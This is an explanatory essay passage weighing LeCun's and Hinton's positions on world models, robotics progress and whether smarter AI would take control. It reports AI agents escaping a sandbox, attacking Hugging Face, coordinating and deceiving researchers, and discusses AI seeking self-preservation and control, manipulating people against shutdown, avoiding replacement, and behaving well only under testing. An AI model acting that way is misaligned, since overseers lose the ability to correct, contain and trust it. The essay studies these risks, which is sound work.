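V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun still worked there, directly tests the idea. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions into account. They gave a robot arm a picture of the result they wanted. The system tried out possible movements in its world model, made the one whose predicted result was closest to the picture, and then planned again.

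V-JEPA 2 could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen, with success rates of roughly 65% to 80%. In a small comparison, it needed 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that generated video frames needed four minutes. V-JEPA 2 placed a cup correctly in 80% of trials, and the other model never did. These results support LeCun's view that a robot plans better with abstractions than with pixels, at least for these two models.

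Its grasp of physics was much weaker. In one of the tests Meta released with it, the system has to pick out the impossible video from a pair that are identical until something impossible happens in one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People were nearly always right, while the video models Meta tested scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. LeCun often points out that babies work out gravity by about ten months, but after a million hours of video, his own kind of system still could not reliably tell possible events from impossible ones.

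In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun trained a small JEPA on text, giving it several descriptions of the same picture but never the picture itself. It learned to represent these descriptions similarly, which required encoding the scene rather than the wording. Next-word prediction, by contrast, links the beginning of a document with its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject.

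They then checked whether the text model and a separately trained image model treated the same things as similar. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they used the image model to find the ten most similar pictures and the text model to find the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of results that match.

| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
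| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-word prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |

The last row matters most because the two small models have the same size and training texts but learn differently. The JEPA also reached about the same score as the next-word model with 42 times fewer training samples.

But even the top-scoring model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten with the image model. A fourth training run of the JEPA scored 0.121, which lowers its average to 0.168. An AI captioner with access to the pictures also wrote most of the descriptions, so the texts may have carried some visual knowledge. And matching an image model's measure of similarity is not physical reasoning. Balestriero and LeCun say their theory doesn't cover JEPAs used as world models, which use a learned predictor and often depend on an action. LeCun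 wants this kind of JEPA for robots.

LeCun's experiment supports the claim that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to learn the one thing it tested. 机器之心's *LeCun证明了：规模从未起作用，下一token路线效率低* (2026) claims in its headline that he proved scale never worked, but his results contradict this, since the small JEPA's score rose from 0.109 to 0.184 when it trained on more data.

### From chatbots to robots

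By the summer of 2026 LeCun was comparing cats with robots. In the ECCV keynote he granted that AI writes code, does mathematics and wins mathematical olympiads, but he asked where the household robot was. A cat can get to the top of a tall cupboard by bouncing off the wall and the furniture. LeCun said engineers can build a robot with the body for this but can't make it clever enough to manage the climb on its own. He also pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time anyone asks.

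His other example was driving. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data and still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. The comparison leaves out the 17 years the teenager has already spent watching things move. LeCun would presumably agree, because he thinks the teenager's world model comes from those years.

Robots have improved quickly, though. Google DeepMind announced in "Gemini Robotics 2.5" (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where the parts and movements repeat and engineers can prepare for them. It is good evidence that robots can do useful physical work, but weaker evidence that they could work in the unfamiliar kitchen LeCun has in mind.

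In "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?" (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported a test that is harder for LeCun to dismiss. It put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid and gave them ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If language models had no model of the physical world, they should have done far worse. But they failed often, and a simulator is tidier than a real house. Nobody has put a cat and a robot through the same tests, so his claim that AI is below a cat is still an impression.

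### How much of the claim is left

LeCun's case is now mostly about the physical world. Of the four abilities he listed in 2024, reasoning is the one he can no longer say AI in general lacks. According to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception to what he told the *Wall Street Journal* two years earlier. His claim about planning is also partly out of date, since AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Memory is a partial case because a model can keep notes and consult them later, but its weights usually stay fixed.

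LeCun also defines intelligence in a way that discounts many of AI's successes. In the keynote he said it should be measured by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. In his view, solving a problem after training for it is only applying a recipe. By this definition, a model that needs trillions of words to learn can be very useful without being very intelligent. This is a sensible thing to measure, but Hinton's forecast is about what machines will be able to do, and a machine that learns slowly can still become more capable than people.

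LeCun's forecasts have been more accurate about physical tasks than about language. He was wrong about the pushed table, and the errors he called unfixable have turned out to be manageable in at least some fields. He had long advocated learning by prediction but expected its big success to come from video, and he told Manyika he was surprised that it worked so well for text. He was right that household robots and fully self-driving cars would be much harder than passing exams. Two of his forecasts are still open. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI could easily take decades, and in January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. With about three years left, language models are still central to the leading systems.

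LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds world models, his alternative to language models, and raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The initials stand for "advanced machine intelligence", LeCun's term for the kind of intelligence found in animals as well as people. When he told researchers at ECCV to stop working on language models and generative models and turn to world models, he was also recommending his company's approach. He held these views for years before he had a company to promote, so his financial interest doesn't explain why he holds them, but it does give him a reason to be slow to give them up.

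## The dispute over whether smarter machines would take control, 2023 to 2026

A machine could surpass people at everything and still do only what they ask. Hinton therefore needs further premises to conclude that smarter machines would be dangerous, and LeCun rejects most of them.

### From smarter to dangerous

Hinton's argument starts with subgoals. An AI system has to break a long task into steps, just as anyone who wants to get to Europe first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two of these, to stay alive and "to get more control" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). A system doesn't need a survival instinct to try to stay alive, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

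In September 2026, Hinton gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a smarter one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in. So Hinton doesn't think that more intelligence always makes things worse, but he thinks that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done". A system could also understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist does.

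In his lectures Hinton also makes an argument about competition. If most superintelligent systems had no interest in power but a few were slightly more inclined to acquire computing resources, those few would end up with more machines. They would also improve faster, because copies of a network can pool what they learn. Over time they would outcompete the others, much as in evolution, even if nobody had designed them to acquire resources.

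Hinton told CNN in May 2023 that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it from them. This is his answer to the suggestion that someone could always switch the machine off, since the machine could talk that person out of it.

Hinton says there are hardly any cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and the only example he offers is a baby controlling its mother. He expects the gap in intelligence between people and AI to be at least as wide, and has compared people to three-year-olds.

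The subgoal step is the most important of these, and whether it holds depends on the task. Controlling the world's power grid would do little to help a system book a restaurant table, but would help it quite a lot in maximising a company's profits for 50 years. The competition step also requires either systems that can obtain machines for themselves or owners who keep giving more machines to the systems that most seek to acquire them.

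### What 10 to 20 percent means

In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). He hadn't calculated this figure. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he gave a lower one to allow for colleagues who thought the danger was smaller. He told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling," as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

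Hinton's public statements have also varied. The headline of El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) gives his estimate as 1%. A month later he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. The figure is best treated as a way of saying the risk is too large to ignore.

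Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected in September 2026 that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in a Guardian interview on 13 October, which Constantin (2026) described in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He said that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

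Huang is right that there are no past cases from which to calculate Hinton's figure, but the same is true of his own estimate of a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Huang also considers concerns about AI safety legitimate and wants companies to put more engineering work into safety. Huang and Hinton also disagree less about 2030 than it seems. If Hinton's risk were the same every year for 30 years, it would come to only about 1.4% to 2.9% over the four years to the end of 2030. His argument puts most of the danger after superintelligence arrives, so his figure for 2030 should be lower still.

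The bus comparison also has a weakness, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, but giving up AI would mean losing benefits that Hinton himself expects, such as new medical treatments. It works better as an argument for inspecting the bus, which is closer to what he proposes.

### Why LeCun doesn't expect machines to seek power

LeCun calls any such estimate a wild guess, but he told Axios that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". His main reason is that the wish to dominate is separate from intelligence. People have it because they evolved as a social species in which status helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Orangutans are clever too, but they mostly live alone, and LeCun thinks they have no wish to dominate. He adds that the cleverest people are not usually the ones who want to be in charge.

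LeCun's point about orangutans is a good reply to the idea that a clever machine would be ambitious by nature, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on ambition. He thinks a machine would seek control because control would help it achieve its other goals. To answer him, LeCun has to show that developers can prevent harmful subgoals, and for this he relies on his design for AI.

LeCun also denies that intelligence decides who controls whom. Heads of research laboratories hire people cleverer than themselves, and politicians direct expert advisers. These are real counterexamples to Hinton's claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, but they are weak evidence that people could control a system as far ahead of them as an adult is of a three-year-old. An adviser is only somewhat cleverer than the politician, needs a salary and can go to prison, and the politician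 has the backing of courts, police and other clever people.

Finally, LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe as they did jet airliners, through decades of careful refinement. In the May 2024 post that popularized his house cat comparison, he imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made jet airliners safe before the jet engine existed.

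The jet comparison is the best part of LeCun's case, since engineers learn a lot from working machines that they couldn't have learned in advance. But it holds only if failures happen early, people notice them, and enough people survive to fix the cause. Hinton disputes the last condition. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian. Testing may also be less reliable for AI than for jet engines, because an AI system could learn to behave well only when someone is testing it.

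### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's proposed way of making AI safe is objective-driven AI. The system uses a world model to predict what each possible plan would lead to. It then works out two sorts of cost. The task cost is high if the plan would do the job badly, and the guardrail costs are high if the plan would break a built-in limit. If *s* stands for everything the world model predicts will happen under a plan, the plan's total cost is

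*T*(*s*) + *G*₁(*s*) + *G*₂(*s*) + … + *G*ₖ(*s*),

where *T* is the task cost and each *G* is the cost for one guardrail. The system carries out the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose a household robot has to put a kitchen knife in a drawer while someone is standing at the counter. The robot loses one point per second, and the guardrail subtracts 10,000 points multiplied by the predicted chance that the knife will touch the person. The robot can reach past the person in three seconds, with a one-in-1,000 chance of contact, or walk around in nine seconds, with a one-in-100,000 chance.

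| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach past | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Walk around | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

A language model learns from training examples to refuse harmful requests, and an unusual request can get past that training. An objective-driven system would have an advantage because it would calculate the guardrail cost of every plan, regardless of the request's wording.

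But the robot's safety depends on how large a penalty the designers set and how accurately its world model estimates risk. If the designers had set the guardrail at 5,000 points, reaching past would total 8 points and walking around 9.05, so the robot would reach past. It would do the same if the guardrail stayed at 10,000 but the world model underestimated the risk of contact as one in 5,000, because reaching past would then total 5. Making the guardrail absolute wouldn't solve the problem. Nearly every movement with a knife carries some risk, so the robot would have to stand still whenever anyone was in the room.

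### Who writes the costs?

In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed an AI system in which a hard-wired part measures the system's "discomfort" and the system acts to keep this low over the long run. He suggested that the discomfort might include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in people's praise and joy. In response, the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to specify this measure safely.

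Byrnes's first objection applies Hinton's subgoal argument to LeCun's machine. If a low battery counts as hunger, and people might decide not to recharge it, the machine can reduce its expected hunger by gaining control over its power supply. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't help much. Curiosity and useful goals like designing a better solar cell lead to the same problem, and curiosity may be necessary for learning.

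His second objection concerns the social drives, which are supposed to keep the machine's other drives in check. No programmer can write a formula for human joy, so Byrnes guesses that developers would ask people to rate videos for signs of joy, praise and pain, train a network to predict the ratings, then fix its weights and build it into the machine. Such a network might give excellent scores to a room of people strapped into beds on heroin drips who keep thanking the machine for the drug. The planner makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores best, and a more capable planner is more likely to find any blind spot in the network.

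Byrnes admits he had to guess at the details because the paper contains only a few phrases about them. He thinks LeCun's design might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone solves this problem first.

LeCun had offered a partial answer in a 2019 online debate with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares Byrnes's worry. He said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add new terms to the objective whenever the machine did something bad they hadn't foreseen. He compared this to societies using laws to shape behaviour. He also argued that a second AI built purely to stop a dangerous one would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

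Adding terms after each mistake is sensible while the mistakes are small. However, it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, in which LeCun wrote that the hard-wired costs must be immutable, even to changes from outside, so that the machine doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. Engineers could still put better costs into the next machine, but the existing one would be working to minimise its old costs, and avoiding replacement might help it do so. LeCun explains how engineers could repair a faulty objective, but not how they could know in advance that a very capable planner's objective is safe.

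### Maternal instincts

The two men's most direct exchange on a remedy came in August 2025. Hinton told the Ai4 conference that people would fail if they tried to stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves. He said developers should instead build AI with "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Most of these AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, he said, "because they don't want us to die". He conceded that he didn't know how to build such AI.

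LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been advocating for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. His guardrails were subservience to humans, empathy, and many low-level rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. In his view, these would do for machines what instincts do for animals. He noted that parental instincts extend to other species, so people look after helpless creatures they might otherwise eat.

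Hinton and LeCun both think that intelligence alone won't make AI kind, that developers must build in the right drives, and that evolution has shown this can be done. Byrnes's question about how to write such drives down therefore applies to Hinton's proposal as much as to LeCun's.

Hinton and LeCun disagree about who would be in charge. LeCun wants subservient machines, while Hinton thinks subservience won't last. Hinton compares people to a baby and the machine to its mother, and describes the baby as controlling the mother. But a baby controls only some of what its mother does, and she decides where they live and when it sleeps. His proposal therefore asks people to give up much of their authority in return for being looked after. LeCun's hard-wired limits would last only if the machine couldn't change them, whereas Hinton's motherly machine could change its instincts but wouldn't choose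 to.

LeCun's low-level rules are the easiest part of either proposal to write and test. They would make a household robot safer but would do little about a system that harms people through software or persuasion, where nobody can list all the dangerous actions beforehand.

In February 2026 LeCun went further and said that language models are intrinsically unsafe. He argues that they act without predicting the consequences, so a guardrail has no chance to rule out a bad plan first. This narrows his disagreement with Hinton considerably, since neither man thinks that developers can reliably control today's leading kind of AI. LeCun is calm because he thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity and that a safer design will replace them. If they became much more capable before they were replaced, his own argument would be a reason to worry.

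### How each man reads the events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

LeCun told Forlini on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about this and other recent incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes, as engineers call such environments, were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

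Hinton drew the opposite lesson. He told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea that rogue agents would learn to talk to one another, "and it's all happened". In the September interview that Ma reported, he stressed that the agents had worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they were doing.

Both descriptions can be true, and LeCun's is less of a rebuttal than he seems to think. Hinton's theory predicts that agents will pursue the goals people give them by means those people never wanted. His argument starts with agents doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", so it doesn't require them to rebel against their instructions. But the incident doesn't show that agents will seek power whatever their task. Hinton himself says these agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw, which is already close to breaking into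 things.

The incident gives the jet-engine argument mixed support. The failure happened early, people discovered it, and humanity survived to fix the cause, as LeCun would expect. But OpenAI disclosed in September that some further hacks occurred after it added safeguards. Its engineers may simply have done a poor job, as LeCun believes. If so, safety depends on companies doing much better work than they have so far.

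One incident can't show how dangerous today's AI is overall. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already done some of this on a small scale when they escaped their sandbox and hid what they were doing.

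This supports LeCun's view that present systems are too weak to be an existential threat. It does not support his comparison with aviation, because airliners are safe through engineering, not limited capability. Hinton can point out that limited capability protects us only until the models improve, and nobody yet knows whether better safeguards will be developed before then.

### Evaluators, containment and treaties

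Hinton wants governments to require independent testing of AI models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration requires evidence that a medicine is safe. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But he has also backed slowing AI development. Leading companies have called for a slowdown, which he considers better than nothing but not enough. After a briefing for senators in September 2026, he said Congress might have only a year left to act.

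Later that month he and more than 20 other researchers published a paper on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that automate AI research compress years of progress into months or less. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the group included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. The group cited Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development done by AI under only light supervision had risen from 1% to 26% within months. They tentatively extrapolated that AI could carry out months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. They expected medical cures to come sooner, but warned that people could lose control of AI, which at the extreme could mean extinction.

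LeCun's aviation comparison is weaker if they are right about the speed, because engineers had decades to make airliners safe. But if he is right that language models lack something essential, automating research on them might mostly produce better language models, unless automated researchers could also discover the missing design. He hasn't ruled out that human researchers could.

On 13 October Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter that asked for an international body on AI containment. The body would set standards for containing models that can hack, and record containment failures. LeCun's complaint about insecure sandboxes is a good argument for such standards, whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction.

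LeCun opposes a treaty on superintelligence. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, and that regulating AI research would be counterproductive. He also fears that strict rules would leave a few large companies in control of the technology. A treaty written today might well regulate the wrong thing, since nobody knows what a superintelligent system would look like. But treaties take years to negotiate, and Hinton told the Guardian that people have only "a couple of years" to adapt.
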